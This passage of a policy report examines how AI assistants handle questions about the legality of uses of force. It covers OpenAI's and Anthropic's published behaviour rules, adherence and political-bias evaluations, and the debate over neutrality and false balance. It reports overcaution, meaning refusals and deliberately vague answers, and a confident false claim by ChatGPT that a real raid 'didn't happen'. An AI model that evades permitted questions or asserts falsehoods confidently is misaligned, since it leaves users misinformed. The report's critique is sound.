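| Two days later | The ministry has removed duplicate names and lowered its count to 38 | The same facts are still unknown. There is slightly less reason to think the attacker should have expected heavy civilian losses |
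| Six weeks later | UN investigators have identified 27 civilians and 11 fighters | The attacker's account of the target is more plausible, but the civilian deaths it should have expected still have to be weighed against the military advantage |

If an assistant said on the first evening that the strike was unlawful because it killed 60 civilians, it would have to withdraw that reasoning two days later. It would also have applied the wrong test, because the proportionality of a single attack depends on the civilian harm the attackers expected. The actual toll is evidence of what they should have expected, but a high toll does not prove that an attack was unlawful, and a reckless attack can be unlawful even if few civilians die. An assistant that explained this from the start would only have to update the number and date after each revision.

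The assistant should not treat the first death toll as a lie unless it has evidence of one. Early counts go up as rescuers reach more bodies and come down as officials remove duplicates. If two sides publish different tolls, the assistant should give both, say who counted and how, and note whether each includes fighters.

The death toll sometimes affects the legal result. A state may claim self-defence in response to an earlier attack on its own people. On the view that only grave uses of force count as armed attacks, the number killed in that attack helps to determine whether the state had a right to respond with force. A revision from 40 deaths to two could undermine the claim, and an assistant that relied on the first figure would need to reconsider its conclusion as well as correct the number.

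## What developers' published rules tell assistants to do

Some developers publish behaviour specifications, which set out how their models should behave. The rules are general, and most of the worked examples concern matters such as taxes or the shape of the Earth, so readers have to work out how the rules apply to a question about an air strike.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has rules on objectivity, refusal, legal advice and uncertainty that apply to questions about whether a government's use of force is legal. This section uses the 27 October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. The December revision mainly added principles for users under 18, and the notes list no change to the objectivity rules in either revision.

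Each rule has a level of authority, which determines who can change it. Neither users nor the businesses that build products on the model can override rules at the two highest levels, called root and system. Those businesses, which OpenAI calls developers and Anthropic calls operators, can override rules at the developer level. At the user level, users can override rules too, unless the operator has said otherwise. The assistant can also depart from guidelines, the lowest level, when the context calls for it, without an explicit request.

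### Is legality a fact or a moral question?

OpenAI gives different instructions for different kinds of question under the heading "Assume an objective point of view". For factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. For matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect the user's preference. For moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural views "without taking a stance". But if the question is about a fundamental human rights violation, such as whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the assistant should clearly state that the violation is wrong.

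The list has no category for contested legal questions. A developer could treat the legality of a strike as a factual question or a moral one, and that choice changes the assistant's answer.

Suppose a user asks whether Russia's invasion of Ukraine was legal. If legality is a factual matter, the assistant should start with the best-supported position, that the invasion breached the UN Charter, and then explain Russia's claim of collective self-defence and why so few accept it. If legality is a moral matter, the assistant should describe Russia's justification and the objections to it, and leave the conclusion to the user. Asked about the February 2026 strikes on Iran, an assistant that treats legality as factual would report how lopsided legal opinion is before setting out the main defence. An assistant that treats it as moral could give the arguments on both sides but would not endorse either.

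The factual treatment fits the question better. OpenAI's euthanasia example is about what the law should be, whereas someone who asks whether a strike was legal wants to know what the law is and whether the strike complied with it. OpenAI also says the context an assistant gives on moral questions should include laws, so the assistant has to describe existing law accurately even when it takes no stance.

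The fit with legal questions is imperfect. Law has no exact equivalent of scientific support, so the assistant would have to look at treaties, court rulings and what states do and say. Some legal tests also require judgement that evidence cannot replace. Two people may agree on every fact about a negotiation and still disagree about whether the attacking state should have given it another month. An assistant could therefore classify each step of the analysis separately, treating whether the Security Council authorised the force as a question of fact and whether further talks were a reasonable alternative as partly a question of judgement.

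The exception for human rights violations covers whether genocide or slavery is wrong, which few users asking about a current war want to know. They are more likely to ask whether a particular campaign amounts to genocide, and the assistant still needs the legal definition and the facts to answer that.

### Attention in proportion to support

Another part of the same rule matters more in practice because it applies to any topic with several perspectives. OpenAI tells the assistant to describe the significant views fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". An answer about the capture of Nicolás Maduro would break this rule if it gave the defence and the criticism equal space, or if it left the defence out.

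On the Maduro raid, an assistant that follows the instruction to give the strongest arguments will draw on Thomas Lee's article and so present a better case than the US government did. If it doesn't name Lee, a user will think those arguments were the government's reasons.

OpenAI also does not specify whose acceptance counts. Several governments with large air forces support the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, while most UN members have taken no clear position on it. How much attention the doctrine deserves would depend on whether an assistant counted governments, counted scholars or weighted governments by their military activity. Acceptance by states is also part of the evidence for a rule of customary law, so an assistant cannot measure acceptance and evidence separately, as it could for a scientific theory.

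OpenAI goes further for questions with "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", which the assistant should answer plainly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". One example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, which suggests that a case must be very clear to qualify. Governments' lawyers can nearly always produce some argument for a war, and OpenAI does not explain how weak an argument must be before it no longer counts as a valid perspective. The rule on proportion is therefore a safer basis for a plain answer about Ukraine, because it lets the assistant mention Russia's argument and still make clear how little support it has.

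### Refusal and legal advice

OpenAI tells its assistant never to avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial. Under the heading "No topic is off limits", the company describes refusing to discuss a polarising event as "itself a form of agenda", on the grounds that silence favours the status quo.

The rule's example is a question about Tiananmen Square. The bad answers include a refusal and a pleasant paragraph about the square's history and national importance that never mentions the massacre. By the same standard, an assistant that responds to a question about a strike's legality with a history of the conflict has not complied, even if the history is accurate. The word "solely" leaves room to decline for other reasons, such as having no information about the event. The rule is only a guideline, so context can also override it, for example when an operator has limited the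 assistant to helping with cooking.

Under a different section, on "regulated advice", the assistant should give users information on legal, medical and financial matters but not "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". This might seem to support refusal. The assistant should also add a short disclaimer or suggest a professional where appropriate. This rule is at the developer level, so an operator can change it but a user cannot.

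Most questions about a strike do not ask for this kind of advice. A newspaper reader who wants to know whether a bombing was lawful has no legal decision to make. But the rule applies if a soldier asks whether to obey an order, or a manufacturer asks whether it may ship parts to one of the armies. Even then, OpenAI's examples favour answering over refusing. When a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, the assistant fails if it only says that it is not a financial adviser. When a user reports getting dizzy on standing up, the assistant should name and explain the typical cause and say when to see a doctor, without giving a diagnosis. An answer to the soldier could similarly give the general rule on unlawful orders and the facts it depends on, and recommend consulting a military lawyer.

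OpenAI's red lines also allow an answer. They forbid using its models to facilitate war crimes, but explaining whether an attack was a war crime does not help anyone commit one.

### Uncertainty and false premises

For cases where an assistant may not know the answer, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. ChatGPT's statement that the Maduro raid "didn't happen" was a confident wrong answer. If it had told the user that it had no information after September 2024, that would have counted as no answer, which OpenAI ranks two places higher.

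The ranking is harder to apply to a legal verdict, because it depends on someone being able to tell whether the answer is right. No court has ruled on the Doha strike, and lawyers disagree about the rule that would decide it. But an assistant can still be right or wrong about parts of the analysis. It can state with confidence that no public evidence shows Qatar directed the attack of 7 October 2023, and that the strike was therefore unlawful if only states can commit armed attacks. It should hedge on whether only states can commit them. Under the ranking, an assistant does better to give its confidence in each part than to attach one level of confidence to the whole answer. It should also avoid needless hedging, since a hedged right answer about Ukraine ranks below a confident one.

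OpenAI lists several causes of uncertainty, including outdated information, unclear requests and questions that nobody can answer definitively. The list does not include rules that lawyers dispute. The closest entry is questions without a definitive answer, but its examples are things like private information and what would have happened if history had gone differently. An assistant that treats a legal dispute the same way may tell the user that nobody can know, when it could have explained who disagrees and why.

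In one of OpenAI's examples, which suits breaking news better, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. A good answer gives the reported reasons and other possible ones, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI marks down answers that state a motive as fact or dismiss everything as speculation. An assistant could take the same approach when asked why a government attacked.

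OpenAI says its August 2026 revision "clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises" and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The revision notes do not quote the new rule. The October 2025 text gives an example of a false premise, in which a user insists that the Earth is flat. The premise that the Maduro raid had happened was different, because it was true but unsupported by ChatGPT's training data.

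### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) lists ideal behaviours for Claude on political topics. According to the list, Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, remain accurate and comprehensive on any topic, and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. It should also be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support, and try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus".

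Anthropic's rules do not forbid Claude from giving a verdict. The rule against unsolicited opinions does not apply when someone asks whether a strike was legal, and the rule on accuracy requires Claude to report when legal opinion strongly favors one side. But the rules mention only empirical and moral consensus and, like OpenAI's, leave out legal consensus. Claude could treat near-agreement among lawyers like agreement among scientists, or it could decide that moral disagreement about a war calls for a balanced answer on the law as well.

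Neutral terms are also harder to find than the list suggests. "Arrest" fits the US government's description of the Maduro raid as law enforcement, while "kidnapping" implies that the description is wrong. "Capture" fits either view. Some events may have no neutral term, and the assistant will then have to say who uses which term.

In one of the character traits it has used in training, Anthropic lists abortion, gun control, political parties, immigration and social justice as topics on which Claude should not take sides. Anthropic did not write this list mainly with wars in mind. Its even-handedness test, which it also ran on other companies' models, mainly covers current political debate in the United States, and Anthropic notes that it did not assess international politics.

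Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) is more direct about evasion. It describes giving "deliberately vague or non-committal answers" to avoid controversy as epistemic cowardice and a breach of Claude's honesty norms. It also says Claude should never regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe. These passages count against both refusing and answering "it's complicated" when the law is fairly clear. However, whether a vague answer breaks the rule depends on why Claude gave it, which an outsider cannot see. In Opper's poll, Claude Opus 4.6 voted "Maybe" on the legality of "the recent" attack. It might have been avoiding controversy, or it might have had no information about the attack.

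Other passages call for restraint. Anthropic points out that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society more than one person doing the same. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose the best response for all of them. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage of the constitution under which Claude should generally keep its political views to itself unless someone asks, as most people who work with the public do. That comparison does not support silence on the law, because a lecturer in international law may keep quiet about how to vote but will usually tell a student whether an invasion met the Charter's conditions.

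Under the constitution, if a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can also explain its meaning within tarot reading without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear. Claude could likewise explain whether a strike satisfies Article 51 without taking a position on whether Article 51 is a good rule or whether the war is just. The user can still ask about those separately.

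Neither Anthropic document makes international law the standard for judging a government's conduct. According to a University of Oxford commentary, the 2026 constitution never uses the term "human rights", whereas the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic includes the rule of law among the values Claude should weigh, but it lists more than a dozen others too, in no particular order.

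### Comparing the rules

The published rules of Google, xAI and Meta are harder to compare with these. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) selected three documents for auditing models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Google document was a set of 23 rules from 2022 for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot that predates Gemini, so it is weak evidence of how Google wants Gemini to answer a question about a strike today. The audit included Meta's Llama models but no Meta document, and it did not cover xAI.

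xAI and Meta have made some instructions public in another form. Anthropic included system prompts in its comparison "where publicly available", and it had them for xAI's Grok 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a model receives before each conversation. It is closer to the product than a specification is, but a company can change it overnight, and it need not explain how to resolve conflicts between rules. The table therefore covers only the OpenAI and Anthropic documents.

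| Document | A verdict | Balance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2025 | Allowed where support is strong, if legality is factual; generally not allowed if it is moral | Attention in proportion to acceptance and evidence | Wrong if controversy is the only reason; better than a wrong answer |
| Anthropic, political topics, November 2025 | Allowed when the user asks for one, if it is accurate | Several perspectives where consensus is lacking | Counts against a model in Anthropic's test |
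| Anthropic, constitution, January 2026 | Honest assessments encouraged, with care about influence on many users | On by default for controversial topics; an operator can turn it off | Never automatically safe; deliberate vagueness is a breach of honesty |

All three documents discourage refusal, the point on which they agree most clearly. They also leave room for an assistant to state the legal tests and apply them, though none of the passages discussed here spells out that approach. The main uncertainty is whether an assistant should give a verdict, largely because the documents have no category for legal questions.

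These rules are all defaults. OpenAI lets operators replace the objective point of view, for example by having the assistant answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that only explicit instructions can change a user-level default like objectivity. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Businesses that use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface do not have to follow Anthropic's list of political behaviours.

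### How closely models follow the rules

A published rule shows what a developer wants, but models do not always follow it. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. It also admits that training can teach the wrong behaviour by accident and can never cover every situation.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. They used 596 short prompts to test 225 "focus areas", each based on one important clause of the Spec. In one example, an operator has told the assistant to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

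GPT-4o complied with OpenAI's rules on 72% of prompts, o3 on 80% and GPT-5 Instant on 82%. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, at 89%. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84% and 87%, so compliance did not rise with every release. Guo and Wolfe think the overall improvement is real, but they expected some increase anyway because OpenAI changed the rules after training the older models. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

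The scores are weak evidence of how models handle questions about war. The 596 prompts cover 225 focus areas, an average of fewer than three each. Guo and Wolfe did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often people ask about each topic, and they warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts are everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model, whereas many users who ask about a military strike have a strong view of the right answer.

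Ahmed and colleagues, at Stanford University and Virginia Tech, ran an independent audit of 16 models from six developers. They used GPT-4.1 to write prompts for every statement in the three documents and kept 20 per statement, 2,360 in all. Their main measure was whether a developer's model followed that developer's rules, as judged by a model from the same developer. Anthropic scored about 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar results, so the gaps do not seem to come from lenient judging of a developer's models by its own judge.

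Two of the audit's detailed results are more relevant here. GPT-4.1 scored lower on regulated advice and on avoiding political manipulation than it did overall. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions and at declining requests without judging the user. These results are old. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, and the audit used Anthropic's 2023 constitution.

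Low scores can also reflect a badly worded rule. Most models did poorly on OpenAI's instruction to prevent imminent harm, which tells the assistant to give only generic advice in an emergency. The judges failed models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though it could save the person's life. A judge that read the rule on regulated advice as literally could fail a careful explanation of Article 51, so GPT-4.1's weaker result does not show that its legal answers were bad.

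Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has tested a particular rule. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, discusses avoiding actions that destroy data but does not clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

None of the overall scores isolates questions about the legality of force, so a model could score 87% and still give false balance on every war. Researchers could test for this by asking about conflicts that range from the invasion of Ukraine to the Doha strike, and grading whether each view receives attention in proportion to its support. For OpenAI's models, they would first have to decide whether legality is a factual or a moral question. A plain statement that the invasion of Ukraine was unlawful would pass if the grader considered legality factual, but could fail for taking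 a stance if the grader considered it moral.

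## The case for and against neutrality

The developers' rules leave open whether an assistant should say that a use of force was unlawful, and the main reason not to say so is neutrality. An assistant is neutral about a use of force if it fairly describes the competing views of its legality and endorses none of them. If asked about the capture of Nicolás Maduro, a neutral assistant would report the US government's justifications and explain why few international lawyers outside the government accept them, but it would not say that the raid was unlawful.

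A neutral answer, as defined here, has to contain the views on the question, so silence is not neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways of approximating neutrality. They include refusal, avoidance and "reasonable pluralism", which means presenting all the reasonable viewpoints. In avoidance, the model gives a related fact instead of an answer, such as the ages of schoolchildren when the user asked about the school budget. Of these, only reasonable pluralism fits the definition.

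Taking a middle position is also different from being neutral. If one side says a raid was lawful and the other says it was not, an assistant that calls it "partly lawful" has given its own verdict, perhaps one that nobody holds. Fisher and colleagues make the same point about politics, where a moderate position between left and right is still a position.

An assistant is even-handed when it treats requests from different political sides equally. If it writes equally good speeches for a senator who supports a raid and a senator who opposes it, it is being even-handed, even though neither speech is neutral.

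### The argument for neutrality

The usual argument has four premises:

1. Reasonable people disagree about whether a given use of force is legal.
2. One assistant talks to a very large number of people, so its opinions could move public opinion more than any commentator's.
3. Neither the assistant nor its developer has a mandate to judge governments.
4. Users should form their own view.

If all four premises are true, the assistant should describe the views and leave the judgement to the user. Each has some merit, but they support neutrality less strongly on a legal question than on a moral or political one.

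Reasonable disagreement is easiest to find where people's values conflict. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of neutrality for AI and limits it to such issues. The definition would apply to whether someone favours carbon taxes, but not to whether the climate is changing. The legality of a strike falls somewhere between these two kinds of question. Lawyers work from a text and past decisions, and they can show that one reading is worse than another, for instance because its supporters would never accept it from an adversary. Reading "armed attack" to cover drug smuggling does badly on that test, since the United States rejects similar reasoning about its own sanctions. It is much harder to settle whether an armed group can commit an armed attack without a state behind it, and judges of the International Court of Justice have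 disagreed about this. An assistant can be neutral on that question and still say flatly that no Security Council resolution authorised the strike.

An AI assistant's large audience is a reason for care, but not always for neutrality. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which talking to a language model changed people's political attitudes, even when nobody meant to persuade them. A wrong verdict would therefore mislead many people, but so would a neutral answer that left them thinking the legality of the invasion of Ukraine was an open question. A large audience favours neutrality most clearly where the rule itself is unsettled. If a popular assistant took one side on the unwilling or unable doctrine, millions of people could come to think the doctrine was settled while most states had yet to take a position.

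Nobody appointed AI companies to judge governments, but the same is true of newspapers and law professors. An assistant's opinion, like theirs, would bind no one. Fisher and colleagues start from a definition of neutrality by the philosopher John Rawls, who was writing about what a state may promote. They extend it to private developers, while noting that companies have free speech rights of their own.

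A more serious worry is that a developer that wants government contracts has a reason not to offend the government when its assistant describes that government's wars. Fortune (2025) reported that an executive order of July 2025 bars US federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". A neutrality rule helps a little, because it keeps the company's opinions out of the answer. But a timid company can also use the rule as an excuse to say less than the evidence supports.

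Developers put most weight on users forming their own view. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) says that AI should help people "make up their own minds", and Anthropic warns that a model which argues more persuasively for one side fails to respect the user's independence. This is the best of the four premises. But to form a view on a legal question, users need to know the legal test, the relevant facts and how expert opinion divides. Users who learn only that the government and its critics disagree have very little to reason with. Respect for users rules out pressuring them or selecting material to favour one side, but it does not obviously rule out giving a conclusion with reasons they can check and reject.

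Another argument for neutrality is that people on both sides will trust a neutral assistant. Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans where they stood on four of 20 controversial issues, then had them rate one AI answer on each issue without knowing which model wrote it. Some were the default answers of five models, and the rest were written by GPT-5.4, which was prompted either to argue for one side or to give each side a short paragraph. On a scale from 0 to 1, the balanced answers averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. Answers that took the reader's own side scored only slightly higher, at about 0.75. GPT's default answers averaged 0.60 among conservatives and 0.72 among liberals on an issue. Harrison (2025), writing about an earlier Stanford study, likewise reports that more users trust models prompted to take a neutral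 stance.

These results show that neutral answers are popular, at least in the United States and on questions of value, but not that such answers would be accurate about law. If an assistant says that most international lawyers consider a war illegal, it will probably lose some approval among the war's supporters, even if the statement is true. Leaving the statement out would be the easy way to win them back. Stray and colleagues suggest that having to satisfy both sides will encourage accuracy. It may discourage errors that readers can notice, but few would notice a misreading of Article 51.

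### False balance

One participant in that study objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying there were "not two sides of this coin". That complaint may show only how strongly the participant felt about vouchers. But it would be fair if an answer gave Russia's legal case for invading Ukraine the same space and tone as the case against it. This would be false balance, presenting a lopsided disagreement as if it were even. Fisher and colleagues accept that pluralism has this drawback, since presenting opposing views equally can mislead users about how credible each one is.

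Defenders of neutrality can reply that an assistant may report how much support each view has without endorsing any of them. For example, "Almost no government outside Russia's circle of allies accepts this argument" describes governments' positions without taking one. This reply largely works, but only if the assistant can decide which views deserve more weight. Critics of neutrality policies have long argued about who gets to decide that.

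Wikipedia's editors face the same problem. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who drafted an early version of its neutrality policy, quotes the current version in *Revive the original neutrality policy*. The current policy requires articles to represent the significant views in reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias", but they need not treat minority views as equally valid. OpenAI has a similar rule that an assistant should give views attention in proportion to their support.

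Sanger rejects this approach. He wrote in his 2002 draft that an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct", and he wants to restore that rule. He argues that informed people disagree about which views are significant and which sources are reliable, so settling both questions first decides the dispute in advance. He thinks the editors favour the outlook of Western academics and of global institutions such as the United Nations. He also objects that they disregard how common a view is in the general population.

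The last objection has little force on a legal question, because the Statute of the International Court of Justice does not include opinion polls among the sources of international law. The complaint about the United Nations is also weaker here than it might be for an article on religion, since a question about the UN Charter is partly about what UN bodies have decided. Sanger's own account of neutrality helps explain why. He says that neutrality is relative to a scope, so an encyclopedia can take the right to own firearms for granted if it covers American politics but not if it covers British politics. Someone who asks whether a strike was legal under international law has set the scope, so an assistant can take the Charter for granted without taking a side on the war.

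Sanger is more persuasive about reliable sources. He says Wikipedia's editors spent years banning or dismissing the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which many scientists later treated as plausible. Legal views can also gain support over time, as the "unwilling or unable" doctrine did after 2012, so an assistant should include minority views and say when it last checked their support. Sanger also repeats complaints that Wikipedia blacklists sources such as Jewish Virtual Library. That site reproduces the US State Department's main legal defence of the Iran strikes, and the text is good evidence of the government's position regardless of the site's reliability.

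The weighted rule is still the better one for an assistant. Sanger's rule says readers should be unable to tell which side the writer thinks is right, which is difficult if the writer accurately describes the support for Russia's argument. But Wikipedia's editors debate weight in public, where anyone can object, while an assistant decides it in seconds in a private conversation. The assistant can partly make up for this by telling the user what it based the weights on, such as a General Assembly vote or a handful of articles.

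A related fear is that assistants will present false balance whenever a user doubts the experts. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that three models did not do this on scientific topics. One of them, Llama, used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was sceptical. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can draw on thousands of existing statements of a scientific consensus, and there may be hardly any statements of consensus on the legality of a strike that happened last week.

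### The advantage of acting first

A government that uses force can create a legal dispute just by asserting a justification. Once a spokesman calls a strike "self-defence", an assistant that gives each side equal treatment has to present that claim as one side of the dispute. The government may also have had weeks to prepare its statement, while its critics are still trying to find out what happened. Fisher and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that neutrality in international conflicts often benefits the stronger nation.

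The objection is strongest in the first few hours and when neutrality means strictly equal treatment. A neutral assistant does not have to treat an assertion as an argument. It can report that the government has claimed self-defence but has not said what armed attack it was responding to. It can add that the Charter requires a state relying on self-defence to have suffered or faced such an attack, which few lawyers dispute. In doing so, however, the assistant begins to apply the legal test, and applying that test is what stops the government from gaining an advantage.

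Neutrality can protect the government using force too. The first account to spread may be an accusation that includes a death toll or picture later shown to be wrong, and an assistant that had already given a verdict based on it would have to retract that verdict. The stakes are also easy to exaggerate, because an assistant's verdict will not undo a strike. The harm of false balance is that a government with a weak justification loses less public support, and nobody has measured how large that effect is.

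### Words that take a side

An assistant has to call the event something, and the available words are often part of the dispute. Russia's government calls its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation", and the Maduro raid can be described as an "arrest", a "capture" or a "kidnapping".

An assistant can test whether a word is neutral by asking if it would be accurate whichever way a court ruled. "Invasion" passes because it describes armed forces entering another country's territory in strength, which can be lawful, as in the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. "Abduction" and "kidnapping" fail because they imply that the act was unlawful.

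| Term | What it describes | Does it depend on the legal answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Almost any planned military activity | No, but it can hide the fact that forces crossed a border |
| Invasion | Forces entering another state's territory in strength | No, although many people hear it as an accusation |
| Capture | Forces seizing a person and holding them | No |
| Abduction | Someone taking a person by force and without right | Yes |
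| Pre-emptive strike | An attack on an enemy that was about to attack | Yes; it assumes that the threat was imminent |
| Aggression | A serious and unlawful use of force by a state | Yes |

A vague term can be less neutral than a precise one. Supporters of the invasion of Ukraine accept the word "operation", but it omits the fact that matters under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which is that one state used force against another. An assistant does better to use the plainest accurate description and attribute other terms to the people who use them. Verbs need the same care, since "the minister admitted" implies that the statement is true, while "the minister claimed" implies doubt.

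A user's question may also contain charged language. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) treats it as one form of bias when a model puts the user's phrasing in scare quotes, and as another when the model repeats and amplifies a charged phrase. If a user asks whether "the kidnapping of Maduro" was legal, an assistant can avoid both by referring to "the raid in which US forces seized Maduro" and then discussing the law.

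Some disputes over wording will remain, but an assistant can at least use the same word for the same conduct. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes one country's action as a "security operation" and another's identical action as an "invasion". Either word might be defensible alone, but using both for identical actions is not.

### How developers measure neutrality

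Anthropic's main test uses pairs of prompts that request help on the same topic but are written from opposing political perspectives, such as the Democratic and Republican positions on healthcare. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, and the tasks include essays, analysis, opinions and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades whether the two replies match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

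In November 2025 Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. It separately measured how often replies acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of replies, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1 and 3% for Sonnet 4.5, while Grok 4 almost never refused. Sonnet 4.5 could score highly for even-handedness while omitting opposing views from about two-thirds of its replies because two equally one-sided essays count as equal treatment.

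Newer models score near the top of the even-handedness scale. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and a fall in refusals from 5.1% to 2.1%. The score rose because the model was fairer in handling requests to write humorous political stories and to try to persuade the user, which have little to do with explaining the law.

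OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, escalating the user's language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Among the older models, the worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The models were least objective when answering charged liberal questions.

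OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. As the company acknowledges, this partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT handles such questions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, still refers to the 2025 evaluation and mentions no later one.

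### What the scores leave out

Neither test covers the situation this report is about. Anthropic's test focuses on US politics and ends after one reply, but people who dislike an answer about a war often argue with it. OpenAI's test began with US English, although OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere. It also left out web search, which an assistant needs to answer a question about a strike that happened that morning.

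The pairs may also represent the wrong opposing sides. Stray and colleagues criticise company tests for assuming a single liberal–conservative divide, because their own participants' views on many issues did not follow one. When the question is about a strike, the opposing sides are often supporters of the two countries, who may belong to the same American party. Stray and colleagues also call the company tests proprietary and opaque, which is unfair to Anthropic, since it published its prompts and grading instructions.

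Even a version of the test about wars would not show whether a model describes either side accurately, because it would check only for equal treatment. If one user asked for the case that the 2026 strikes on Iran were lawful and another for the case that they were not, a model could invent a Security Council resolution in both replies and still receive full marks for even-handedness. The test could also penalise an accurate model, because an honest essay defending the legality of Russia's invasion will have weaker evidence than one against it, and a grader comparing the strength of the evidence might record the gap as bias.

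Grading models also differ on what counts as engaging with a question. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. On a legal question, this standard determines whether such a reply counts as neutral or evasive.

Abboud and colleagues came closer to a useful test. Working with specialists in international law, they wrote 61 scenarios of genocide, aggression, war crimes and other violations, then swapped the names of the aggressor and the target while keeping every other fact the same. On a scale from 0 to 15, where 0 means identical treatment, seven open-weight models averaged between 2.87 and 4.96 for pairs of countries in conflict or political tension. Every model was less consistent about those pairs than about fictional or uncontested ones,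 mostly in how it framed the events and assigned responsibility. However, only five scenarios concern aggression, and a model that misread the UN Charter in the same way for every country would still do well.

Balance within a single answer is also measurable. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) compares 6,645 answers from eight models with lists of arguments on each side of 28 issues. It records which arguments each answer asserted, which ones the model kept when limited to 50 words, and how much space each argument received. By all three measures, all eight models leaned libertarian on social issues and left on economic ones. In one answer on capital punishment, Grok 4 mentioned arguments for abolition only to dismiss them. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model covered more than 58.4% of the listed arguments, so an assistant always has to choose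 what to include, and a short neutral answer depends heavily on that choice. The paper's lists have roughly equal numbers of arguments for each side, which suits capital punishment. Anyone adapting the method to the invasion of Ukraine would need a list that reflected the state of legal opinion, and would have to defend that list.

A chatbot can treat both sides alike and still get the facts wrong, so a test that also measures accuracy and sourcing can produce much worse results. Bloomberg Government reports that in a May 2026 study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok by the company Forum AI, answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. The study's questions differ from Anthropic's, so the two results are not directly comparable.

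## Stating the legal tests and applying them to the known facts

An assistant goes beyond neutrality when it checks a government's claim of self-defence against the UN Charter. It goes further when it gives a conditional answer, in which it states the legal test, applies it to the known facts, and identifies which unknown facts or disputed rules would change the result. If none of these could change it, the assistant can use the same method to reach a verdict.

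An assistant can work out such an answer in six steps:

1. Identify the act and the legal question.
2. State the legal basis that the government claims.
3. State the legal test.
4. Apply the test to the established facts.
5. Name any disputed rule that affects the result, and say who holds which view.
6. Say how far the conclusion goes and what would change it.

This is the order of work. The written answer should open with the conclusion.

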